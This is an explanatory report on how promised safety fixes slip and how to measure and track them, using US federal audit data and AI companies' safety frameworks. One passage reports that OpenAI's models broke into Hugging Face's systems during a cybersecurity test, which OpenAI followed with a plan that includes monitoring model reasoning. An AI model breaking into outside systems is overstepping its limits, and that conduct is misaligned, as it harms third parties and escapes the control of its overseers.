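# Promised safety fixes: how often they slip, and how to track, verify and enforce them at AI companies

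## From a safety finding to a working fix

In February 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a draft safety policy, made up largely of placeholders, and promised a final version by 10 May. xAI missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

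When an auditor, inspector or outside tester finds a safety problem in an organisation, the organisation usually promises to fix it by some date. The recorded problem is called a finding, the work to correct it is remediation, and the promise is a safety commitment, whether or not a law backs it. Federal auditors in the United States have tracked such promises for decades, and the White House budget office had rules on them by 1982. AI companies started much later and are still developing their practices for recording, checking and closing safety promises.

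### Safety frameworks and the people who check them

The document that xAI delivered late is a safety framework, a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A few companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

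Some promises in a framework fall due on a set date, and others when a particular event happens. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the AI company Anthropic's framework, describes both kinds. Anthropic commits to keep a set of protections (filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security controls) in place once its models reach certain thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An overseer who doesn't know that a model has crossed a threshold can't know that Anthropic has broken this promise. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals with target dates, so anyone can check whether those dates have passed.

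An overseer is anyone who checks on a promise from outside the team that made it. AI companies have several kinds, and none of them does the whole job. California and the European Union have regulators with legal powers, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) opens by stating that it complies with the California law. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models but do not regulate. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, on terms they agree with each company. Boards can see material that outsiders cannot. Anthropic, for example, gives an unredacted copy of its goals to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Watchdogs such as The Midas Project work mostly from what companies publish and the answers they choose to give. The Future of Life Institute's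 *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded the companies and gave none better than a D for planning against existential risks.

### Eight steps, and who decides at each

*Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up* (Young, 2024) sets out who must do what at US government agencies after an audit. Young was then head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

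An auditor decides what counts as a problem and usually attaches a recommendation. The auditor is either an inspector general, who is an agency's own watchdog, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. The agency can dispute the findings before the report is final; GAO generally gives it between 7 and 30 days to comment on a draft.

The agency's managers decide whether to agree with a recommendation. If they agree, they must give the corrective actions they plan, where appropriate, and the dates for them. If they disagree, they must explain why. The recommendation should generally be "resolved" within 180 days, but it can be resolved without being fixed, because the term covers both an agreed plan and a decision by management that no action is necessary. For a GAO recommendation, "resolved" means only that the agency has sent its response to Congress and GAO.

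The managers also write the corrective action plan, which names the steps, the owner and the due date. The agency head appoints a senior follow-up official, who must make sure that the process exists and the work gets done. The 180-day limit applies only to deciding. The circular requires the work itself to be "timely" but sets no deadline, so an agency that gives itself three years breaks no fixed limit.

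Then the team that owns the problem works on the fix, and the danger remains until the fix is done. An interim safeguard limits the danger in the meantime. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was keeping a significant number of research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The pause has no end date, but unlike a due date alone, it puts the burden of delay on OpenAI, which can't restart the work until the fix is in.

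Next, the follow-up official should verify with the inspector general, "as appropriate", whether the action managers have reported is complete. The phrase "as appropriate" allows considerable discretion.

Closure is the decision that a finding needs no further action, and it has fewer rules than the earlier steps. GAO decides when to close its own recommendations and uses two labels. In a report on the Defense Department, GAO explained that "closed-implemented" includes action that meets the intent of a recommendation without following its letter, while "closed-not implemented" covers cases where the department doesn't intend to act or where events have made the recommendation obsolete. A count of closed items can therefore include refusals. For inspectors general's recommendations, GAO urged OMB in 1992 to specify what agencies must do before closing one. The 2024 circular defines resolution,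 corrective action and management decision, but not closure.

The last step is the effectiveness check, a later test of whether the fix removed the problem. Manufacturers regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration must do this check as part of corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Under Circular A-50, officials confirm that the work is complete and periodically review how well the follow-up process works, but they don't have to test individual fixes later.

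An AI company can make nearly all of these decisions itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of dated goals, is a useful example because it shows much of the reasoning behind its claims. One goal was to build an in-house method of breaking through the company's own safeguards (red-teaming) that would do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for breaking them. In October 2026 Anthropic declared the goal met, nearly three months early. Its automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. That is far better evidence than most promises get. Still, Anthropic set the goal and chose, ran and graded the test, and the comparison covered its biological weapons filters although the goal had also named chemical weapons. Outsiders can notice this mismatch only because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves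 the original wording.

### When a recommendation becomes a promise

An auditor's recommendation becomes a commitment when the agency agrees to it, because the auditor, Congress and the public can then reasonably plan on the fix. An agency that rejects a recommendation and does nothing may be making a bad mistake, but it hasn't broken a promise, so a count of broken promises should exclude such cases.

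However, agencies sometimes agree to a recommendation on paper with no plan to act on it, so it stays open in the records and nothing happens. Paul (2026), a former assistant inspector general at the Energy Department, reports this in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*. These cases should still be counted as promises, even though the agency never meant to deliver, because people reading its reply can't tell it from a sincere promise.

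A promise also needs a date before anyone can call it late. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* ends with a four-part plan to harden the research infrastructure, monitor the models' written reasoning, improve their alignment, and centralise the response to incidents. The plan is detailed, and even includes a target of 30 minutes for getting an alert to staff, but it has no completion date for any of the four parts. Much of it says that OpenAI "is developing" or "is implementing" something, which could still be true in 2028. OpenAI may well have dates internally, and a committee of its board oversees the company's safety practices, but outsiders have no dates to check its progress against.

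Anthropic made the same choice openly. In May 2026 it announced a major project to improve how it retains customer data for safety purposes, but declined to set a dated goal for it because other internal processes would create enough pressure. That may prove true, but without a date, outsiders won't be able to tell when the project is overdue.

### What can become of a promise

Once a promise has an owner and a date, it can end in one of seven ways.

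- Delivered on time: the whole of the original promise, by the original date. Anthropic promised an internal report on data retention by 1 April 2026 and finished it on 29 March.
- Late: the date passes and the work arrives afterwards, or never. xAI's framework is an example, and Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes it six months late, because it counts from an earlier deadline under the Seoul pledge.
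- Re-dated: a later date replaces the first one, so that the item no longer counts as overdue. Ten days before the first phase of a project on extreme security was due, Anthropic moved the date from 15 May to 30 September 2026.
- Narrowed: something arrives, but less than the promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, and the agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 fall short of that in the judgement of Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
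- Withdrawn: the organisation takes the promise back. Anthropic retired a goal on keeping its models in line with their published principles 18 days after the target date; it had done much of the work, but had stopped routine checks of training data because they turned up nothing new.
- Closed without proof: the record shows the item as finished and nobody can show that it is. In GAO's *Audit Resolution*, the 1992 audit behind its advice to OMB, agencies had closed 18 of 34 recommendations without enough documentation, and eight with the work incomplete.
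- Fixed but recurring: the work is done and the problem comes back or never leaves. US aviation regulators had dealt with 26 of 32 issues at the airline SkyWest and noncompliance persisted, according to AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*, though some of it may belong to the six issues still open.

A slip is any failure to deliver the original promise by its original date, including promises that are late, re-dated, narrowed or withdrawn. If an item was closed without proof, the record can't show whether it slipped. A fix that fails to hold is a separate problem, since the organisation may have delivered exactly what it promised, on time.

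A real promise can fall into more than one category. Anthropic's archive lists the extreme security project as "Completed September 30, 2026", 138 days after the original date of 15 May. By then Anthropic had built working prototypes, more than the first phase called for, but had put little effort into the physical security controls in the project's description. Whether this counts as one slip or two matters less than having a record of the original date and wording, because the status line alone shows neither change.

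### Cohort rate and backlog

Two people can count honestly from the same records and report very different figures for how often promises slip. Suppose a company makes ten promises every 1 January, each due within twelve months. It always delivers nine of them after six months and the tenth after five years.

The cohort rate is the share of promises made in one period that the company delivered within a given time. Here it is 90 per cent at twelve months for each year's promises, so one in ten slips.

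The backlog is the set of promises open on a given day. After some years of this pattern, an inspector who visits on 1 December finds five open promises: this year's slow one and the slow ones from the previous four years. Four of the five are overdue, so the inspector can truthfully report that 80 per cent of the company's open safety promises are late. On 1 March, this year's nine quick promises would also have been open, and the overdue share would have been four out of fourteen, or 29 per cent.

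The reason is simple arithmetic. The average number of open promises of a given type is the number made each year multiplied by the years each one stays open:

quick promises: 9 × 0.5 = 4.5

slow promises: 1 × 5 = 5

So the slow tenth of the promises makes up more than half of the average backlog. A manager deciding where to send staff needs the backlog, while anyone judging how far to trust the next promise needs the cohort rate.

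Published records mix the two. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), from the space agency's inspector general, lists 101 recommendations still unimplemented and 13 new ones in the half-year to September. The backlog could mean that fixes have stalled, or that a modest number of slow items has built up over several years. HHS-OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* for September 2026, from the health department's inspector general, shows 1,051 open recommendations and 3,529 implemented and closed. The open ones make up 23 per cent of the total, but that figure is neither a cohort rate nor a measure of lateness, because it pools recommendations that are years old with those from the month before. GAO's *Recommendations* page comes closer to a cohort rate, with about 75 per cent implemented over four years, but it includes recommendations that agencies never agreed to and doesn't account for due dates.

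The easiest mistake in calculating a cohort rate is to mishandle the age of the promises. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO found that 53 per cent of the 1,122 recommendations it made to the Defense Department over 2014–2017 were still open, and explained that newer recommendations are less likely to have been carried out. A cohort rate needs to measure every promise at the same age, such as two years after it was issued, and exclude any that are not yet that old.

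## How many audit recommendations are carried out

US government agencies carry out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within five years. By the end of September 2025, they had fully implemented 77 per cent of those made in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025, published in January 2026. Agencies move much more slowly on the recommendations GAO considers most important, finishing about 15 per cent of them in a year. Neither figure shows whether a fix arrived by its due date or whether it worked.

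### How GAO and the inspectors general follow up

Congress requests or requires nearly all of GAO's work. When GAO's auditors find a problem, they try to write a recommendation that addresses the cause, goes to someone with the authority to act, and is specific, feasible and cost-effective. GAO made 1,833 recommendations in fiscal 2025. It can't force an agency to follow them, but Congress can write a recommendation into law, hold hearings or withhold money.

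GAO's staff update the status of each open recommendation at least once a year. When an agency says it has acted, the staff have to verify and document the action, which they may do by interviewing officials, obtaining documents, looking in the agency's databases or asking its inspector general. GAO counts a partly implemented recommendation as not implemented. If the staff conclude that the agency has fully implemented a recommendation, a senior executive on the audit team and GAO's quality assurance office both review that conclusion.

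Inspectors general keep similar records for their own agencies. The tracker of the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG) lists each recommendation's current status, its closure date and whether the agency agreed with it ("concur" or "non-concur"). Agreement can be a poor predictor of whether an agency carries out a recommendation. In one unusual audit, of how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set rates for overhead costs, NIH rejected six of the seven recommendations and accepted one. HHS-OIG closed three of the six rejected recommendations as implemented and the accepted one as unimplemented.

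### The six-month limit and the yearly list

The 180-day limit for deciding what to do about an audit used to be stricter. The older version of Circular A-50 allowed at most six months, while the 2024 version says only that agencies should generally decide in that time. For audits of organisations that receive federal grants, the six months have usually run from the day the government receives the auditor's report. By then, the agency is supposed to issue a "management decision", a written statement of the corrective action it considers necessary.

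A second rule, the Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act, relies on publicity. It requires agencies to list, in their annual budget request to Congress, the recommendations from GAO and their own inspector general that have been open for more than a year. Congress therefore sees the unfinished work when it decides their funding. The list can be out of date. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* (2025) was published in June 2025 but gave the position as of 30 September 2024, at least eight months earlier.

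Federal law also has a term for the end of the process, "final action". Counsel Stack's *5 U.S.C. § 405 (Reports)* defines it as completing everything that management decided was necessary. If management decides that nothing is necessary, that decision is itself the final action. An agency that plans too little can therefore take final action and leave the problem in place.

### GAO's implementation rate since 2020

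For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, GAO reported implementation rates of 77, 76, 77, 75 and 70 per cent for its recommendations. The rate rose to 77 per cent in 2025, which looks like a recovery from a bad year.

Until 2025, GAO measured recommendations four years after making them, and then it switched to five. The 2024 and 2025 rates therefore cover the same recommendations, those of fiscal 2020. Agencies had implemented 70 per cent of them by September 2024 and 77 per cent by September 2025. Because the later figure includes an extra year of work, the rise can't show whether agencies were getting better at carrying out recommendations. A four-year rate for the recommendations of fiscal 2021 would have been the natural test, but the change left the series without one.

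GAO disclosed the switch. It argued that government problems increasingly involve several agencies, and that its historical data showed agencies still working through recommendations in the fifth year. From those data, GAO expected agencies to have carried out 70 per cent of recommendations after four years and 74 per cent after five, so 77 per cent was better than expected. But that expectation was low, since the four-year rate had been at least 75 per cent in every year from 2020 to 2023. The rate also fell short of GAO's target of 80 per cent, which it had missed in each of the previous five years too.

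GAO gives a rate of "about 75 per cent" over four years on its website, which matches the average of the 2020 to 2024 rates. The most recent four-year rate is five points lower.

After four years, agencies had still not carried out 30 per cent of the 2020 recommendations, but they carried out nearly a quarter of those in the fifth year. Some recommendations take much longer. In 2016 GAO advised the Education Department to set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the department did so in October 2024. The White House budget office took just over ten years to follow a recommendation to add tax breaks to its inventory of federal programmes. A recommendation still open after five years may yet be carried out, but the people it was meant to protect will have gone without it all that time.

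The share of recommendations carried out varies by agency. In letters to agency heads in summer 2026, GAO put it at 73 per cent for the Energy Department, 72 per cent for NASA and 67 per cent for the Defense Department. Defense also trailed in 2023, when its four-year rate was 69 per cent against 75 per cent for the whole government, MeriTalk reported. Its latest rate is lower even though the department had an extra year to act on the recommendations.

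Defense also had 1,567 open recommendations in July 2026, up from 1,447 two years before. That total reflects the department's size and how much auditing it gets, as well as how slowly it acts. GAO points out that some recommendations are always open because it keeps making new ones.

### High-priority recommendations

GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities and writes to the heads of the departments about them, usually once a year. A recommendation qualifies, whether or not it concerns physical danger, if carrying it out could significantly improve how government operates, for example by saving large sums, eliminating fraud or making progress on a problem that GAO rates as high-risk.

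In April 2025, GAO named 30 priority recommendations for the Department of Energy. The department implemented five of them over the next fifteen months, according to a 2 July letter to the Energy Secretary in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO removed the priority label from two others and added one new priority, leaving 24.

NASA implemented none of the three GAO priority recommendations it had a year to work on. GAO's letter to NASA of 12 August, also in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), lists four, but one was new. One recommendation GAO highlights, made in December 2019, is to estimate the full cost of Artemis III, which NASA had planned as its first crewed Moon landing since Apollo.

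The Defense Department's list of priority recommendations shrank from 79 to 53. The department implemented 17, according to its letter in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), while GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven recommendations to the list. A recommendation can lose the label while the problem remains, so a shorter list is weak evidence of progress.

The table adds five agencies. Figures for Homeland Security come from HSToday, a trade publication, and those for Veterans Affairs come from Legis1, which covers Congress. The rest come from GAO publications on the Internal Revenue Service (2026), the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration. The starting figure for the General Services Administration is calculated from the later counts. The periods range from about nine to fifteen months.

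| Agency | Priorities at the start | Implemented | Left the list without implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 79 | 17 | 16 |
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 | 2 |
| Energy | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal Revenue Service | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| General Services Administration | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| NASA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 228 | 35 | 24 |

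Together the eight agencies implemented 35 of 228 priority recommendations, or 15 per cent. Of the agencies with earlier results, the two with the longest lists had also implemented less than a quarter the year before. Energy implemented seven of 30 in the year to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) and three of 27 in the period up to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). Defense implemented 19 of 89 and then 15 of 90, according to MeriTalk and GAO. NASA implemented two of five and then none, but its numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

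The 15 per cent and 77 per cent figures don't show that agencies neglect the most important recommendations, because the first covers about a year and the second covers five. If agencies finished 15 per cent of the remaining priority recommendations every year, they would complete about 56 per cent in five years. That is still well below 77 per cent, but GAO carries unfinished items over from one letter to the next, so difficult ones accumulate on the priority list. The figures don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from this accumulation and how much from difficulty, cost or reluctance. They also don't show whether the letters speed anything up, since nobody knows how quickly agencies would have carried out the same recommendations without them.

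An agency can have a high overall implementation rate and still make little progress on the recommendations that would change the most. Veterans Affairs has implemented 88 per cent of the recommendations made to it five years earlier, far above the government average, but it completed only two of its 29 priority recommendations in a year.

Sometimes an agency delays so long that a recommendation becomes obsolete. In 2019 GAO advised NASA to update the cost estimate for its Orion crew capsule to match a planned launch in April 2023. NASA didn't, the launch slipped, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented because the April 2023 date no longer applied.

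### How old the open recommendations are

Federal inspectors general together have 13,120 open recommendations. Roughly 4,000 have been open for less than a year, 6,000 for one to five years and 2,000 for more than five (these don't add up to the total because of rounding). So about two in three are more than a year old. This doesn't mean that two in three recommendations take more than a year, because slow ones stay in the backlog and quick ones leave it.

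The health department's tracker includes a 2018 recommendation from HHS-OIG that New York refund $5.5 million to the federal government for emergency-alarm services it had charged to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The responsible federal agency agreed, but the recommendation was still open in September 2026, with the next update due in October. By the end of 2018, HHS-OIG had closed two other recommendations from the same audit as unimplemented, although the agency had agreed to those as well.

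Cases like these make the tracker's headline counts hard to interpret. In May 2026 HHS-OIG reported 1,085 "unimplemented" recommendations and 3,387 "implemented and closed", which together account for all 4,472 in the tracker. Recommendations with the status "closed unimplemented" must therefore be in one of these two groups. Either the backlog is smaller than the first count suggests, or the second count includes fixes that were never made.

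### The audit of the Medicare agency

In January 2019 HHS-OIG checked how well the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, was meeting the six-month limit. Its report, *Although the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Has Made Progress*, covers 461 audit reports with 1,371 recommendations that CMS either resolved during fiscal 2015 and 2016 or should have resolved by the end of fiscal 2016.

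CMS had resolved 1,231 of the 1,371 audit recommendations, or 89.8 per cent, and the other 140 were unresolved and past due. It had resolved 826 within six months, which is 67 per cent of the resolved recommendations but only 60 per cent of the total.

As in Circular A-50, a recommendation counted as "resolved" once CMS had either carried it out or drawn up a plan to do so. HHS-OIG stated that it was not reviewing the corrective actions themselves. In principle, CMS could have resolved all 1,371 on time without correcting any problems. If an AI company says it has "resolved" 90 per cent of its testers' findings, readers need to know whether it has fixed the problems or only planned to.

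The 89.8 per cent isn't a cohort rate either, because the pool combined recent recommendations with older ones from audit reports dating as far back as March 1996. Of the 140 unresolved recommendations, 39 were more than five years overdue, and those 39 were overdue by an average of more than nine years. HHS-OIG put the money attached to the 140 at $138.6 million, excluding one disputed recommendation worth $15 billion. CMS had decided against that recommendation, and HHS-OIG refused to accept the decision as a resolution. The auditors disclosed the omission and explained that such a large sum would have distorted the total, but a reader who saw only the summary would greatly underestimate how much money was in dispute.

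CMS had improved a great deal since fiscal 2006 and 2007, when it met the six-month limit for only 19 per cent of the recommendations it resolved and ended the period with 1,188 overdue. CMS credited stronger controls. It was comparing its records with the inspector general's every month, and its tracking system flagged recommendations that had gone four months without a decision so that staff could chase the responsible office before the deadline. Both measures are inexpensive and easy to copy. But HHS-OIG noted that a smaller workload was probably another cause, since CMS had 1,371 recommendations to deal with, down from 4,650 in the earlier period.

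CMS told the auditors that it had since resolved 97 of the 140 overdue recommendations and expected to resolve the other 43 by early 2019. On 1 June 2023, HHS-OIG closed its recommendation that CMS clear the 140. It closed the audit's other recommendation on the same day, so the date may only be when someone dealt with the paperwork, and it doesn't prove that CMS was four years late.

A separate audit checked whether CMS had actually collected $498 million in Medicare overpayments that auditors had identified and the agency had agreed to recover. CMS reported collecting $272 million (55 per cent), but its documents supported only about $120 million (24 per cent), according to Healthcare Finance News. The auditors also found that CMS hadn't acted on the recommendations of an earlier audit, which had found that $332 million of $416 million was uncollected. Two of the newer audit's nine recommendations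 remain open in HHS-OIG's record.

### What GAO counts as implemented

GAO's checks go beyond reading agencies' own reports, so the 77 per cent is more credible than most such figures. However, GAO writes the recommendations, decides when agencies have carried them out, and reports the result as a measure of its own performance. This gives it some incentive to recommend things that agencies are likely to do, and to count recommendations as carried out when they are only nearly complete. Its label "closed-implemented" already covers action that meets a recommendation's intent without following its wording.

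Other features of the measure lower the rate. GAO gives no credit for partial work and keeps refused and obsolete recommendations in the total, so the remaining 23 per cent includes cases in which no agency broke a promise. The published figures offer no good way to tell whether these effects outweigh GAO's incentive to be generous. The 77 per cent is best read as the share of recommendations on which agencies satisfied GAO within five years.

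An agency can also satisfy GAO while remaining far from fixing the underlying problem. In 2022 GAO found that the US Navy had no comprehensive plans for predictive maintenance, which uses sensors and data to service equipment before it breaks, and hadn't identified an office to run it. By fiscal 2025 the Navy had written the plans and identified the office, and GAO listed this among the year's benefits from its work. GAO said this put the Navy in a better position to work out how to adopt predictive maintenance. It doesn't show whether ships and aircraft now break down less often.

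Many recommendations have little to do with safety. The areas GAO highlighted for NASA in 2026 were programme costs, cybersecurity risk and the measurement of contracting performance. Some of GAO's work bears directly on physical safety. The road safety regulator established pedestrian safety tests in December 2024, after GAO pointed out that the government's ratings of new cars included none. GAO classed 48 per cent of the non-financial benefits it recorded in fiscal 2025 as "public safety and security", but that category also includes foreign policy and international trade. GAO's implementation rates, both for the whole government and for single agencies, give every recommendation the same weight, whether it concerns a missing crash test or a missing cost estimate.

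## How often dated corrective action plans run late

Some federal records list a due date for each fix, so they can show how many ran late, which GAO's implementation rates can't. The most useful ones cover computer security. At least 13 per cent of security fixes ran late at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and at least 7 per cent at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The true shares could be higher, because neither record identifies fixes that were finished late but before the count. Other audits give figures as high as 88 per cent, but most of those cover a backlog or a sample chosen for its problems, or measure lateness against a general deadline rather than one set for the particular fix.

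### What a plan of action and milestones contains

US law requires every federal agency to have a process for planning and documenting how it will correct security weaknesses. The standard tool is a corrective action plan called a "plan of action and milestones". Each plan lists the tasks, the money or staff time they need, the milestones and the completion dates, according to *Plans of Action and Milestones* (2025), from the Social Security Administration's inspector general.

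USDA OIG's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) describes how the Department of Agriculture manages corrective action plans. After an audit or assessment finds a weakness, staff name the people responsible, rate the risk, estimate the cost and set a completion date. They must supply evidence when the work is finished, and reviewers are supposed to check closed plans each month and reopen any without enough evidence.

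The agency that has to do the work therefore also chooses the date. It can instead accept the risk, which means leaving the weakness in place and documenting why. This can be reasonable, for example when an agency still needs an outdated system that it can't fully secure, but it ends the promise to fix the problem.

Agencies can also extend their dates. An IRS unit that changes a due date has to justify the change in the plan. The IRS defines a plan as "late" if it is still open after its *original* due date, so a new date shouldn't make a late plan look on time. The IRS tracks corrective actions promised after audit reports in a separate system, where a central audit office approves extensions and closures, according to *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024), by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

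Many plans lack required information. USDA OIG found that parts of the Agriculture Department weren't recording completion dates and milestones, though the numbers are redacted in the public version of its report. SSA OIG also kept its detailed findings private, to avoid helping attackers. DOT OIG (2013) reported that, of more than 6,700 open plans at the Transportation Department, about 37 per cent had no planned start date and almost 65 per cent listed no cost. A plan with no completion date can never be overdue, so an agency with poor records can look more punctual than one that keeps good ones.

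### Late plans at the IRS

TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023) covers 4,370 plans that the IRS created between January 2018 and August 2022, leaving out drafts, duplicates and cancelled plans. By the end of that period the IRS had finished with 3,139 of them, 778 were in progress, and 453 were late.

The late plans make up 10 per cent of the total, but that total includes 778 plans in progress that hadn't reached their due dates. Without them, the share is 453 out of 3,592, or 13 per cent. The 3,139 finished plans include 166 in which the IRS had accepted the risk. If those count as withdrawn promises, at least 17 per cent of the 3,592 slipped.

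The real figure is probably higher, perhaps much higher. When the IRS completes a late plan, its status changes from "late" to "completed", so a fix due in 2019 and finished in 2021 is no longer counted as late. Tracking can also start late. The IRS is supposed to enter a weakness in its tracking system within 60 days of finding it, but it missed that limit for 1,381 of the 4,370 plans (32 per cent).

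Of the 1,231 plans still open in August 2022, 453 (37 per cent) were late. The 13 per cent above is lower because it is the same 453 plans as a share of a larger total.

TIGTA examined 401 of the plans more closely. In 295 of them (74 per cent), the IRS had left out a required status update or a required comment on the due date, or hadn't properly justified a changed date. TIGTA counted these faults together, so the 74 per cent is not a rate of unjustified extensions. The IRS also didn't complete the closure review within the required 60 days for 138 (49 per cent) of the 282 plans in the sample that it had finished with. TIGTA picked the 401 plans by judgement, so these percentages may not hold for the other plans.

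For its 2024 audit, TIGTA tested 20 of the 270 technology-related corrective actions that the IRS had closed over four years, choosing ones it considered higher risk. Sixteen were complete and effective, two failed, and TIGTA couldn't test the other two because the systems were changing.

In one of these, the IRS had promised to fix high-risk weaknesses within its own time limits. It closed the item in November 2020 based on an updated procedure and a desk guide, with no evidence that anyone had fixed the weaknesses on time. Scans in 2023 still found high-risk weaknesses left unfixed past the 60-day limit. In the other, the IRS set up the process it had promised for documenting the risks of outdated software. When TIGTA checked in 2024, 939 outdated software versions were running on the network, and the IRS could produce the risk documents for three of them.

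A sample of 20, with two failures, is too small to give a reliable rate, and TIGTA was looking for risky cases. But the IRS isn't the only agency that has wrongly closed items. SSA OIG identified 45 recommendations that the Social Security Administration had agreed to and closed as implemented without implementing them.

### Missed and moved dates at Veterans Affairs

The closest example of a true cohort comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Congress required VA to commission an independent security assessment, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE found 442 weaknesses in five important computer systems. In October 2024 VA sent Congress a plan with an estimated completion date for each system. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) gives VA's reported progress up to July 2025.

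By then the dates for three of the systems had passed.

| System | Due date | Weaknesses | Fixed by July 2025 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 5 | 31 December 2024 | 107 | 96 | 11 |
| System 4 | 31 January 2025 | 56 | 47 | 9 |
| System 3 | 30 March 2025 | 107 | 107 | 0 |
| Total | | 270 | 250 | 20 |

So 7 per cent of the weaknesses were still open after their due date. This is a good result, but it makes VA look more punctual than it was, because the department had already fixed 215 of the 442 weaknesses when it submitted the plan. GAO doesn't say how many of the 215 were in these three systems. If the proportion was the same as across all five, about 139 of the 270 remained to be fixed, and the 20 late ones would be 14 per cent of those. Some of the other fixes may also have been finished after the due date but before July.

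A single date for a whole system can hide delays to the most urgent fixes. VA's policy is to fix high-risk weaknesses within 60 days. Two of the 29 high-risk weaknesses that MITRE found were still open after 17 to 21 months.

VA was slower to reform its security programme as a whole. MITRE had found problems in 11 areas, and by July 2025 VA had completed 20 of the 55 actions it planned in response. The October 2024 plan gave completion dates for ten of the areas. Nine months later, VA had moved four of them:

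- Medical devices, from September 2025 to May 2027
- Detecting attacks, from September 2025 to September 2026
- Recovering from attacks, from September 2025 to some time in fiscal 2026
- Protecting against attacks, from June 2025 to some time in fiscal 2026

For the first three, VA changed each date before it arrived, so you can see the delays only by comparing the new dates with the October 2024 plan.

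VA inspectors also reported in February 2026 that staff hadn't fixed several critical and high-risk weaknesses within the department's time limits and hadn't written the action plans required once those limits had passed (VA OIG, 2026).

VA, however, says it cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93 per cent in fiscal 2025, FedScoop reported. That could reflect a lot of repair work, but accepting risks, or closing old plans and opening new ones for the same weaknesses, would also reduce the number. The percentage alone therefore can't show how much safer VA's systems became.

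### Grant audits and repeat findings

Organisations that spend large amounts of federal grant money, such as universities, housing providers and local governments, must have an annual audit. They respond to its findings with corrective action plans, which are supposed to name a responsible person, the action and an expected completion date. ProcurementExpress' *Corrective Action Plans*, a commercial database, holds about 64,000 of these plans.

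The plans vary widely. One is a promise to draw down federal funds on the day a cheque is written, with no start date. Another, from a housing authority, has seven detailed steps and a named official, and takes effect immediately.

Even a plan with a clear date can leave the main problem unfixed. A housing project had missed ten of twelve monthly payments into its repair reserve, a shortfall of $25,000. Its plan gives 31 March 2027 as the expected completion date, but the action due by then is a monthly schedule for tracking payments. The project will pay the missing $25,000 "as future funding and cash flow allow", so it could meet the deadline without having paid any of it.

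The Federal Audit Clearinghouse, the government's public database of these audits, marks findings repeated from an earlier year. A repeat finding is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a fix is late. One university in the ProcurementExpress database is replacing its student records system to correct a finding, and expects to finish in autumn 2029. Auditors could report the same problem every year until then even if the project stays on schedule. As a sensible interim safeguard, the university is training staff and has brought back an experienced former employee to help with its reporting.

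Repeat findings are common in federal security audits. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) closed six of the previous year's 23 recommendations and carried over the other 17 (74 per cent). VA rejected the new report's recommendations, arguing that much of the work was under way or done. MeriTalk reported that 44 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations to the Energy Department (70 per cent) were still open in the fiscal 2024 review. Many such recommendations are broad. For example, one recommendation is that VA improve how it reviews and updates its security documents, so an auditor who finds a few outdated documents can keep it open despite real progress elsewhere.

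The U.S. Department of Education's *Semiannual Report to Congress on Audit Follow-up* (2024) lists 17 internal audits that were open at the end of March 2024. Nine of them (53 per cent) were still open more than a year after the department decided what to do about them. For two of the nine, the work was finished and only the closure review remained. Another counted as open because the department had not yet dealt with one of its 37 recommendations.

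Five audits of outside organisations were also still open more than a year after the department's decision. The oldest dates from January 2004 and concerns a University of Illinois grant, from which the department was still recovering about $1 million. The largest sum, $22.4 million from a 2009 audit of a student lender, was under appeal.

### Did anyone check that nursing homes fixed their problems?

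When state inspectors find that a US nursing home has broken federal care or safety rules, the home must submit a correction plan. According to HHS-OIG, the state agency must then confirm that the home has corrected the problem, by visiting again or obtaining other evidence.

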